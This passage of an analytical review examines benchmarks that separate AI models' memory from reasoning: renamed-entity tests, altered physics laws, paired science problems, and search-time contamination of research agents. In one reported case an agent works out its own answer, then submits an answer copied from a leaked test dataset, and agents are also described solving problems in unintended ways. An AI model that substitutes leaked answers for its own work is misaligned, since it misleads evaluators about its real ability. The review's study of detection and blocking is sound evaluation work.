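Gu and colleagues tested models on 1,200 such questions, each of which combines facts from several documents. The table gives F1 scores, which award partial credit for matching words. In one-step retrieval, the system searches the documents once before the model answers. In interleaved retrieval, the model alternates between reasoning and further searches. In the last condition, the model receives ten documents, including all the ones it needs.

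| Condition | GPT-5-mini, real names | GPT-5-mini, invented names | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real names | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| One-step retrieval | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Interleaved retrieval | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| All needed documents | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

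Without documents, both models score about 20 on questions with real names and near zero on questions with invented ones. The near-zero scores confirm that the models can't get the answers from the invented questions alone, so the gap of about 20 points measures what they can answer from memory.

One-step retrieval widens the gap between GPT-5-mini's scores on real and invented names by 4.0 points. Gu and colleagues conclude that retrieval reinforces the models' reliance on parametric knowledge, but the wider gap is weak evidence for this. Without documents, the gap cannot exceed the real-name score of 21.6, because the invented-name score cannot fall below zero. Documents add 28.2 points with real names and 24.2 with invented ones, so they help almost as much with invented names. More importantly, GPT-5-mini with one-step retrieval scores only half as well on invented names as on real ones.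 Someone who tests a retrieval system on well-known subjects may therefore expect far too much of it on new ones.

Part of the gap comes from the search. For GPT-5-mini, one-step retrieval found 56% of the needed documents with real names and 45% with invented names. The search system uses a language model to index the documents, and this model may work less well with unfamiliar names. A missing document also matters less when the names are real, because the model being tested can sometimes recall the missing fact. Gu and colleagues could separate these two effects by giving the model matching documents in both versions, regardless of what the search finds.

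Interleaved retrieval narrows GPT-5-mini's gap to 16.2 points, 5.2 points smaller than the gap without documents. It finds 59% of the needed documents with real names and 52% with invented names, so better searching probably accounts for some of the improvement.

When the models have all the documents they need, the gap disappears or reverses. GPT-5-mini's two scores are nearly tied, but two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, score 10.3 and 9.2 points higher with invented names. Unfamiliar names therefore do not seem to make the reasoning harder. Gu and colleagues suggest that recalling the real facts interferes with models' use of the text, which would support the DeR2 team's view that models have trouble switching from memory to evidence. The scoring is another possible cause, because a model may add a real city's province or use another of its names, which lowers the F1 score,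 whereas it has seen only one name for an invented city.

In a second task, an agent must get from one document to another by following links. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links, it succeeded 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with invented names. When it could also read the documents, the gap narrowed from 31.0 points to 21.7. Memory still helps an agent that can read everything on the page. For example, an agent heading for Brussels can pick the link to Ghent because it remembers that both cities are in Belgium. A gap in this task therefore does not mean that the agent reasons badly about new material.

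### What renaming leaves unchanged

SynthWorlds changes only proper names and dates, so models can still use everything they know about hospitals, elections, oxygen and the laws of physics. Gu and colleagues chose this design so that the invented world would make sense. For example, a child's grandparents must still be older than its parents.

This limits how useful renaming is for science questions. The software would not rename "iodine", because it isn't a proper name, so a model could still answer the half-life question from memory. Element names can also reveal who a renamed person really is. If a document describes einsteinium as named after some unfamiliar scientist, a model can infer that the scientist is Einstein, so Gu and colleagues removed such documents.

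They suggest extending the method to mathematics by changing the notation, for example from x and f(x) to α and φ(α). That would catch a model that had memorized only the exact symbols. But a model that had memorized a theorem's proof could still rewrite it in the new notation, which is much easier than finding the proof.

The questions are also a narrow test of reasoning. They mostly require a model to look up one fact, use it to look up the next, and keep track of the chain. A model that scores 90 with invented names can follow links between unfamiliar facts, but the score is little evidence of whether it can derive a formula from them.

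### Changing the laws of physics

To make scientific knowledge itself unreliable, a tester has to change the science. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, altered 12 well-known laws of physics by changing their exponents or operations. They did this in stages, so that each law has easy, medium and hard versions. For Newton's law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², one series is:

- easy: F = G′m₁m₂ / r^1.5
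- medium: F = G′(m₁m₂)² / r^1.5
- hard: F = G′(m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5

The constant G′ has different units from G, so that the result is still a force.

One altered law of radioactive decay replaces N = N₀e^(−λt) with N = N₀e^(−λ′t^1.5), where N₀ is the original amount and N is the amount left after time t. Suppose iodine-131 obeyed the new law and half of a sample still remained after 8 days. Then λ′ × 8^1.5 = ln 2. An eighth of the sample remains when λ′t^1.5 = 3 ln 2, and dividing the second equation by the first gives

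(t/8)^1.5 = 3, so t = 8 × 3^(2/3) ≈ 16.6 days.

The familiar answer of 24 days is now wrong, and so is the familiar method, because later halvings take less time than the first. Changing a law can therefore change the steps of a solution as well as the facts, so this kind of test holds the reasoning fixed less strictly than renaming does.

In NewtonBench, the model has to discover the altered law from experiments. It chooses inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and a simulation returns the result. It gets up to ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 sets of inputs in each. In the simplest setting, it measures the target quantity directly. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger system, and the model gets only the system's output. If the law is for the speed of sound, for example, the output might be the time an echo takes to return from a wall. The prompt provides the other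 laws in the system.

With 108 altered laws and three settings, there are 324 tasks. An answer counts as correct if the formula has the same form as the hidden law, even if the constants have the wrong values. GPT-5 was the best of the 11 models, with an average of 75.9% over four runs:

| Setting | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on its own | 90.3% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
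| Simple system | 92.4% | 81.9% | 64.6% |
| Complex system | 72.9% | 63.2% | 40.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 65.4% overall and 16.7% on hard laws in complex systems, where every other model scored below 6%. The three models that do not reason before answering scored below 10% overall.

When GPT-5 could measure the law directly, it did almost as well on the hard versions as on the easy ones. This is good evidence that it was working from the measurements, since a model that recited textbook laws would fail on every version. Its accuracy fell much further, to 40.3%, when it had to infer a strange law from indirect measurements. That drop could reflect poor choices of experiment, mistakes in algebra or a failure to think of the right formula, and the score does not show which.

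Zheng and colleagues also tested the models with random errors added. The smallest level they tried, 0.0001, lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12–16%. Letting models write and run code helped weak ones, raising GPT-4.1 from 5.8% to 18.9%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that stronger models use code to fit curves and then accept a formula that is only approximately right, though they call the evidence for this suggestive.

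Their main results include only altered laws, so they have no equivalent of the knowledge advantage gap. A run with the original laws in the same simulations would show how much familiarity helps. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) instead controls how much prior knowledge an agent receives in a physics task.

Knowledge of physics can also mislead a model in these altered worlds. In one of the easy gravity laws, F = G′m₁/r², the force depends on only one of the two masses. A physicist would be reluctant to propose this, because two bodies of different mass would then pull on each other with unequal forces. A model that rejects the formula for the same reason is marked wrong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their laws are physically implausible and present them as stress tests.

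*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticizes recent interactive physics tests more broadly, arguing that they usually alter a known law and tell the model which variables matter, "leaving the conceptual part of scientific discovery largely unprobed". The criticism applies to NewtonBench, whose rules prohibit adding variables to a law. *DiscoverPhysics* instead has agents place test particles in simulated worlds with unusual forces and work out the laws from how the particles move.

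### Known formulas with new terms

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures recall and discovery separately on the same problems. It tests 14 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on 118 problems collected from published research in six disciplines.

In the recall test, models saw only a description of a problem's input and output variables and had to give the published formula. A model had recalled a formula if at least three of its five attempts matched the published one. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all 14 models, 46 by none, and 61 by some but not all.

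Huang and colleagues then created a hidden law for each problem by adding new structure to a published formula. The models ran simulated experiments, with random errors based on those in the original data, and tried to find the whole law. They found at least the published part 92% of the time for the 11 formulas that every model remembered, and 61% of the time for the 46 that none remembered. But they found the whole law only 12–13% of the time, however familiar the published formula was.

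Memory evidently helps models find the known part of a law but not the new part, and it may even make the new part harder to find. A model has to find the published part to find the whole law, so these figures imply that models that found a well-remembered formula went on to complete the law about 14% of the time, compared with about 20% for an unremembered one. In one extreme case, the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models found the published form and none found the full law, perhaps because they stopped once they recognized the familiar formula. But the comparison includes only 11 well-remembered problems, and the unremembered formulas that models found may have been the easier ones.

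GPT-6 did far better than the average model, finding the whole law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose published formula no model had recalled. This is fairly strong evidence of derivation, though some of the additions are not entirely new to science. One is a term for the energy that earthquake waves lose as they travel through rock. This idea is standard in seismology, so a model could recall it and try adding it.

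### The same steps in two sciences

The tests described so far replace real facts with invented ones. IsoSci, by Abdaljalil and colleagues, replaces them with real facts from another science. It contains 144 pairs of problems, and the two problems in each pair should need the same steps but no shared scientific knowledge.

In one pair, the first problem asks for the pressure of 2.0 moles of an ideal gas at 300 K in 49.2 liters. The second asks for the pH of a weak acid, given its concentration C = 0.10 M and its dissociation constant K = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. For both, the solver recalls a formula, puts in the values and calculates:

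- P = nRT/V = 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2 ≈ 1.0 atm
- pH = −log √(KC) = −log √(1.8 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2.9

The two calculations follow roughly the same steps, but the second needs a square root and a logarithm, so a model could get the chemistry right and still fail on the math.

In most pairs, the first problem comes from a public benchmark, such as GPQA Diamond or MMLU. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the second problem in each pair, and three judge models rated the pairs for matching logic, separate knowledge, equal difficulty and completeness. About half of the 429 candidate pairs passed, and Abdaljalil and colleagues kept 144 of these to balance the subjects.

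They used the pairs to study why reasoning before answering helps models with science. Reasoning might help a model carry out the steps more reliably, or it might help the model remember more of the facts it needs. They compared a reasoning mode with a standard mode in five cases. For Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, they switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The other three cases compared separately trained models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.

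A problem counts as a gain if the reasoning mode answers it correctly and the standard mode does not. Abdaljalil and colleagues define the ratio

R = (pairs with a gain on exactly one problem) / (pairs with a gain on at least one problem).

Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that better reasoning should help with both problems in a pair, since the steps are the same, so a gain on only one would come from knowledge of that subject. Of the 69 pairs with any gain, 63 had it on one problem only, so R is 91.3%. They conclude that, on short problems like these, reasoning mode works mainly by helping models recall relevant facts. KRUX and other studies give some independent support for the idea that reasoning aids recall, but R adds very little evidence for it.

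### What ratio to expect by chance

Suppose that each problem has the same probability p of being a gain, regardless of what happens with its partner. The probability of a gain on exactly one problem of a pair is 2p(1 − p). The probability of a gain on at least one is 1 − (1 − p)², which equals p(2 − p). The expected ratio is therefore

2p(1 − p) / [p(2 − p)] = 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

The expected ratio is close to 100% when p is small, because two rare events seldom fall in the same pair. Qwen3-32B had 21 gains in 288 problems, so p is about 0.073 and the expected ratio is about 96%. The observed ratio was lower, at 89.5%. The table uses the same formula for the other comparisons.

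| Reasoning mode / standard mode | Pairs with one gain | Pairs with two gains | Observed ratio | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini / GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on / off | 17 | 2 | 89.5% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on / off | 8 | 0 | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B / Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 | 77.8% | 96% |
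| All five | 63 | 6 | 91.3% | 97% |

Gains scattered at random would have produced a ratio even higher than 91.3%, so this ratio is not strong evidence for recall. By chance, about two pairs in total should have had gains on both problems, and six did. Better reasoning would produce a slight excess like this, but four of the six pairs come from one comparison, so the excess is not much evidence of better reasoning.

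The high ratio is consistent with Abdaljalil and colleagues' conclusion, because gains from recalling unrelated facts would be scattered across the pairs. Random changes in the answers would also scatter the gains, so the ratio can't be used to tell the two apart.

Real improvements in reasoning could also produce a high ratio. A gain is possible only where the standard mode fails, and Gemini 2.0 Flash already solved 62.2% of the problems in standard mode. If a reasoning mode solved every problem, the remaining 37.8% would all be gains. If the standard mode's failures were independent of the pairing, the formula would give a ratio of 77% with p = 0.378, and perfect reasoning would look like an improvement mostly due to knowledge. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they describe the ratio as an upper bound on how much gains depend on knowledge.

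### Losses, missing answers and faulty pairs

The ratio also leaves out losses, the problems that a model solves in standard mode but fails in reasoning mode. Qwen3-32B had 21 gains and 20 losses, and Gemini had eight gains and nine losses. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that reasoning mode had no significant effect on either model's accuracy. Small changes in how a model works through borderline problems would produce similar numbers of gains and losses, so there may be no real benefit to explain. A simple check would be to calculate the same ratio for losses. If it were also above 90%, a high ratio for gains would not be a sign of better recall.

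The similar performance of the two modes is unsurprising. The prompt told the model to "think step by step" in both, and the final answers were similarly long in a sample of 20 pairs of responses. Abdaljalil and colleagues therefore compared written reasoning with written reasoning plus a separate thinking stage, a much smaller difference than reasoning versus none.

Across IsoSci and three other benchmarks, 23% of the 10,926 model calls returned no valid response, mostly because the model reached the length limit. On IsoSci, Qwen3-32B gave no valid answer to 88 of the 288 problems in reasoning mode and 86 in standard mode. The main results count these as wrong, so a gain from reasoning mode may only mean that the standard response reached the length limit.

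Abdaljalil and colleagues repeated the calculation for three of the comparisons using only valid responses. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 37% to 54%, but its ratio hardly changed, at 87.5%. Across the three comparisons, the ratio fell only from 95.3% to 94.4%, which shows that missing answers did not cause the high ratio. The new calculation still does not support the interpretation, because a small number of scattered gains would give a high ratio whether or not missing answers were included.

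The comparison between o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini has a further problem. The reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 36.8% on IsoSci, against 61.5% for GPT-4o-mini. It was also 19.2 points behind on MMLU's science questions but 19.2 points ahead on the much harder GPQA Diamond. Abdaljalil and colleagues take this to mean that conclusions about reasoning models depend on the choice of benchmark, but the grading software may have misread o3-mini's answers. The software looks first for the words "Final Answer" in bold, then tries several other patterns and, if they all fail, takes the last number in the response. A model that wrote the correct letter in plain type could lose the point. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that manual checks found grading errors in under 3% of cases, but they do not break this down by model. It would be worth reading some of the 87 responses in which o3-mini lost to GPT-4o-mini.

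Some pairs may also be faulty. One published example asks for the probability that an average falls within a range, first for people's oxygen intake and then for the concentration of a salt solution. Both problems need the same statistics and hardly any physics or chemistry, so the pair violates the rule against shared knowledge. The reference answer to both is 0.6247, which is correct only for the first. The second answer should be about 0.88, the share of a normal distribution between −2 and about 1.29 in standard units.

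If one problem in a pair has a wrong reference answer, a model that reasons correctly on both can get credit for only one. Its improvement then counts as a gain in knowledge, which raises the ratio. Two experts checked a sample of 50 candidate pairs. The judge models had accepted 17 of the pairs on which the experts agreed, and the experts rejected one of those 17. This suggests that most accepted pairs are sound, but the experts were rating how well the problems matched, so a pair they approved could still have a wrong reference answer.

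Abdaljalil and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems of three to five steps whose questions contain all the necessary data. They do not extend it to long derivations or forming hypotheses, which are closer to research. They also note that a model may work through steps internally even when its visible reasoning is turned off, and that separately trained models differ in more than how they reason.

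The pairs would be more useful if testers used the approach of KRUX and DeR2, stating the formula and constants in both problems of each pair, and also ran each mode several times. Any advantage that reasoning mode owes to better recall should then mostly disappear, as in KRUX's comparison of trained and untrained models. The problems would have to be hard enough for reasoning mode to have an advantage, which IsoSci's were not for Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

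## Search agents that find the test answers on the web

A tester who renames cities or pairs problems decides which facts reach the model. That control largely disappears when the model can search the web. A search agent is a language model connected to a search engine and a page reader, and it works in a loop:

1. It reasons about the question and its findings so far, and decides what to do next.
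2. It sends a query to the search engine, which returns a ranked list of links with short excerpts.
3. It opens some of the pages and extracts whatever looks useful.
4. It repeats these steps until it is ready to answer or reaches a limit.

An agent given the iodine question might look up the half-life of iodine-131 and work out the rest. It might also find a homework site that has the same question with the answer, "24 days". The second case is search-time contamination, in which a model can copy the answer even if it never saw the question in training. The risk grows each time someone reposts the test.

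### The first measurements

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) were the first to study the problem, in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA and about 1% in SimpleQA. In one log, the agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the answer in the copied dataset, and submitted the dataset's answer.

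On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which a difference in difficulty cannot explain because the questions were the same. On GPQA, the agent did no better on contaminated questions than on clean ones, but its accuracy on the contaminated ones fell when Hugging Face was blocked, an effect the first comparison had hidden.

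The leak affects 3.4% of the questions, so it adds only about half a point to the whole score, even if the 15% means percentage points. But Han and colleagues looked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained the test's name, so they would have missed copies on blogs and in papers. They also tested agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which almost never retrieved Hugging Face links, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

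### Three levels of leakage

A link to a dataset does not prove that the agent saw the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels, each with its own detector:

- Benchmark metadata leakage means that the search results include a link to a place where the test might be. The detector looks for certain words and sites in the web address.
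- Question-context leakage means that a page the agent opened contains the text of the question but not its answer. The detector finds the longest run of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
- Explicit answer leakage means that the page contains both. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checks for long verbatim stretches of the question with the correct answer attached. A similar question with a different patient or different lab values does not count.

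The metadata detector's criteria are very broad. Its list includes all of GitHub, a site that mostly hosts software, and words such as "test" and "question", so the address of a page about a blood test could trigger it. The answer detector is much better. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, people confirmed 37 of the 39 leaks it flagged. On the first 160 questions of a similar test, Medbullets, every flag was right, and the detector found 83% of the leaks that people had identified. Given how few leaks there were, that must be either five out of six or ten out of twelve.

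Wang and colleagues mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba whose logs show every query and page. They used five medical tests and 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For MMLU and MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, they dropped the shorter half of the questions, which they considered more likely to need only recall. The last column of the table combines two groups that they report separately.

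| Test | Questions | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% |
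| Humanity's Last Exam, subset | 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 (2.0%) | 100% |

Wang and colleagues say the agent reaches over 95% accuracy once it has found the answer, however hard the test is. That is true of three of the tests, and accuracy on MedMCQA was just short of that. On MedXpertQA, whose questions have ten options, the agent still got about a quarter of the leaked questions wrong. Websites sometimes list the options in a different order, which can mislead an agent at first, though in the published example the agent corrected itself a step or two later.

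In the logs for MedQA, the agent's current answer was right 8% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 90% of the time one step later. This jump overstates the effect of the leak, because steps at which the agent had not yet given an answer count as wrong.

### Whether leaked questions are as hard as clean ones

Wang and colleagues measure how much contamination raises scores by comparing questions with and without leaks, assuming that the two groups are about equally hard. Their results contradict this assumption. On MedQA, the agent got 92.8% of the questions right when the metadata detector found nothing and 88.0% when it found something. On MedMCQA, the figures were 90.2% and 86.1%. When the agent found the text of the question without the answer, its accuracy was even lower, at 69% on MedQA (only 16 questions) and 62% on MedMCQA (115 questions).

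Rereading a question should not make it harder, so the agent probably searches longer when a question is hard and therefore comes across more exam sites. Wang and colleagues' step-by-step analysis of the agent's progress fits this explanation. They calculated a hazard ratio, which measures how much an event changes the chance of reaching the right answer at each later step. After the agent found a leaked answer, that chance was between 2.2 and 8.9 times as high, depending on the test. After only a trace appeared in the search results, it was lower than usual on five of the six tests.

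Wang and colleagues could check the assumption using the answers they already have for every question with search turned off, by seeing whether the agent did equally well on the two groups. It would be even better to rerun the leaked questions while blocking the pages that contain the answers, as Han and colleagues did.

### Where the 4% comes from

The study's main result is that contamination can raise scores by up to 4%, a figure from Humanity's Last Exam. Wang and colleagues do not give a formula, but the figure matches the 4.0-point difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of leakage (20.8%).

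This is a poor estimate of what leaks added. The agent answered 21 of the other 72 questions correctly, but for 18 of those 21 the detectors found neither the question nor the answer on any page it opened. The gap between the two groups' scores, 29.2% and 20.8%, could also be chance, since its margin of error is about 14 points. The same subtraction on MedMCQA would imply that contamination lowered the score by 2.9 points.

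Only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer. The agent got all three right, so the detected leaks added at most 2.0 points to its score. Excluding those questions lowers the score by 1.5 points, to 23.3%.

MedMCQA is a more serious case, because the answers to nearly a quarter of its questions leaked. The agent got about 85% of the other questions right. If it would have done as well on the leaked questions without the leaked answers, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its score. If it would have gotten only 72.5% of them right, which was its score without search, the leaks added about 5.4 points, over a third of the apparent benefit of searching. The true figure could be higher if the leaked questions are harder than average.

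### Commercial agents

Commercial agents usually show only their final report and the pages they visited, so Wang and colleagues compared the text of those pages with the first 100 MedQA questions and checked the matches by hand. Gemini Deep Research had opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100. Step Deep Research had done so for nine, and Valyu, which searches a more restricted set of sources, had done so for none.

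Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have changed its score, even though the leakage rate was 60%. But the same agent would presumably find answers just as easily for a test it could not pass without search, and there the effect could be large.

When tested on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions drawn from the abstracts of medical papers, Valyu also found the question and answer together. It did so in 65 of 100 cases according to the appendix, or 78% according to the main text. Whether this counts as contamination is debatable, because PubMedQA normally supplies the abstract with the question. An agent that finds the abstract has retrieved what the test would have given it.

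### Searching or confirming

Even an agent that never finds a leaked answer may remember a likely answer and use the web only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigates this with BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions designed to require persistent browsing. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly at least once in four attempts.

The researchers then let six models search a collection from which they had removed every document that supported the answer. On average, the models answered 6.2% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% with no search at all. Similarly, most models in DeR2 did better with no documents than with a set that included distractors.

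The researchers conclude that agents depend on what they already know and fail when the web does not confirm it. The instructions could also explain much of the drop. When the models had no tools, the prompt told them to make their best guess and commit to it. When they could search, the default prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that remembers a likely answer but withholds it because it finds no support is following those instructions, and a scientist might well prefer that. Giving the models the same advice about guessing in both conditions would show how much of the drop comes from the instructions.

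The search logs are better evidence. For every model whose logs the researchers analyzed, more than half of the queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page. When a search found supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Starting a search from a guess is reasonable, and people do it too, but failing to use the evidence it returns is harder to defend.

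To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote LiveBrowseComp, 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the previous 90 days. They took these facts from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and left out widely reported events. Three people tried each question, and the researchers dropped it if anyone solved it within 30 minutes. They also dropped questions that a person could answer from older sources.

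Without tools, all the models scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. A separate group of people solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they tried and 30% of those from BrowseComp, which suggests that the answers to the new questions are not much harder to find. So a good part of the models' BrowseComp scores probably came from what they already knew. Background knowledge is useful in a search, so relying on it isn't cheating, but BrowseComp scores will overstate how well the models answer questions about recent findings.

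*LiveBrowseComp* also claims, too strongly, that rankings on older tests no longer reliably predict performance. The same three models lead on BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, and the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.74. Most of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which was last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without it, the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.92.

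LiveBrowseComp will not stay new for long. One sample question is about a short film released in March 2026, a month before GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff. The researchers also distribute the test through Hugging Face, where Perplexity's agents found answers to other tests. The questions are chains of clues about obscure films and software bugs, so they test whether an agent can find new facts and link them, but barely test whether it can derive a result from them.

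### Blocking, checking and secrecy

The simplest remedy is to block sites that host test answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic combined this with a review of transcripts, as described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. It blocked a list of sites in both the search tool and the page reader. Another Claude model then read every transcript for signs of leaked answers, people checked the ones it flagged, and Anthropic marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases.

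On BrowseComp, an improved detector later flagged 11 problems that a team of Claude agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning the problems is fairer than marking all 11 as wrong, which would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

A blocklist that includes GitHub and Hugging Face also cuts agents off from papers, code and data that a researcher would want them to use. Copies of the test data on other sites remain accessible, and new ones keep appearing. Many datasets include a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that helps developers filter the data out of training, but Han and colleagues found reposted copies with the string removed.

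Testers can also restrict a search to pages from before the test's release. When Han and colleagues tried this, scores on Humanity's Last Exam fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research. The excluded pages may have included leaked answers, but also ordinary new information. The filter relies on dates that websites supply, so some newer pages get through and some older ones may be excluded. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that date filters are not good enough for credible tests of this kind, and they recommend frozen, dated copies of the web.

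Published search logs let outsiders look for leaks that the tester missed, and Han and colleagues released all of theirs. But logs contain the questions and often the answers, so publishing them can spread the contamination. Keeping the questions private avoids that problem until someone runs a search agent on them, because the agent sends pieces of each question to a search company. Outsiders also cannot check a private test for errors.

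### Fixed collections

If a fixed collection of documents replaces the live web, every agent searches the same pages. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built one for BrowseComp in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it find web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. To make the search harder, the team added pages that ordinary web searches returned for parts of each question. The finished benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, with about six supporting documents per question.

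A tester can change one part at a time and keep everything else the same. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a search tool that matches words and 70.1% with one that compares meanings. On the live web, someone might have mistaken that difference for one between two models. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% and 35.4% with the same two tools, and 93.5% when it received all the supporting documents, so nearly all of its failures came from not finding documents. Qwen3-32B was 25 points behind GPT-4.1 when both searched with the better tool, but only 10 points behind when both received the documents.

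Other settings have to stay fixed too. The search tool showed models only the first 512 tokens of each document, and letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. When Anthropic regraded GPT-5's existing answers with its own judge model and instructions, the score rose from 70.1% to 72.9%.

Searching a fixed collection loses the realism that *CAFE* (2026) counts as the strength of live search. The agent never has to cope with a search engine that ranks advertising first or a result published yesterday. The test is also narrower. Chen and colleagues had to drop 436 of the original 1,266 questions, mostly because o3 or the students could not assemble the evidence, and the dropped questions may well have been the hardest to research.

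The collection is also tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues added millions of other pages, bringing the total to 9.8 million. That is nearly 100 times the original size, though they describe it as ten times larger. The better search tool stayed ahead, but its advantage for Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They tested only two weak agents this way, so it is uncertain how a strong one would fare. A later version, which *CORE* (2026) uses, moves the questions to an independently built collection of 553 million web documents and keeps only the questions for which the new documents support every step.

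Nor does a fixed collection stop a model from remembering answers, so a tester still needs a run without search for comparison.

For questions about new science, the more important limit is that the collection contains the answer to every BrowseComp-Plus question. Some documents contain it only implicitly, such as a list of an author's publications when the question asks how many there are, but the agent's main job is still to find it. DeR2 has the opposite limit, because models tested on it have to derive the answer but never have to search for documents.
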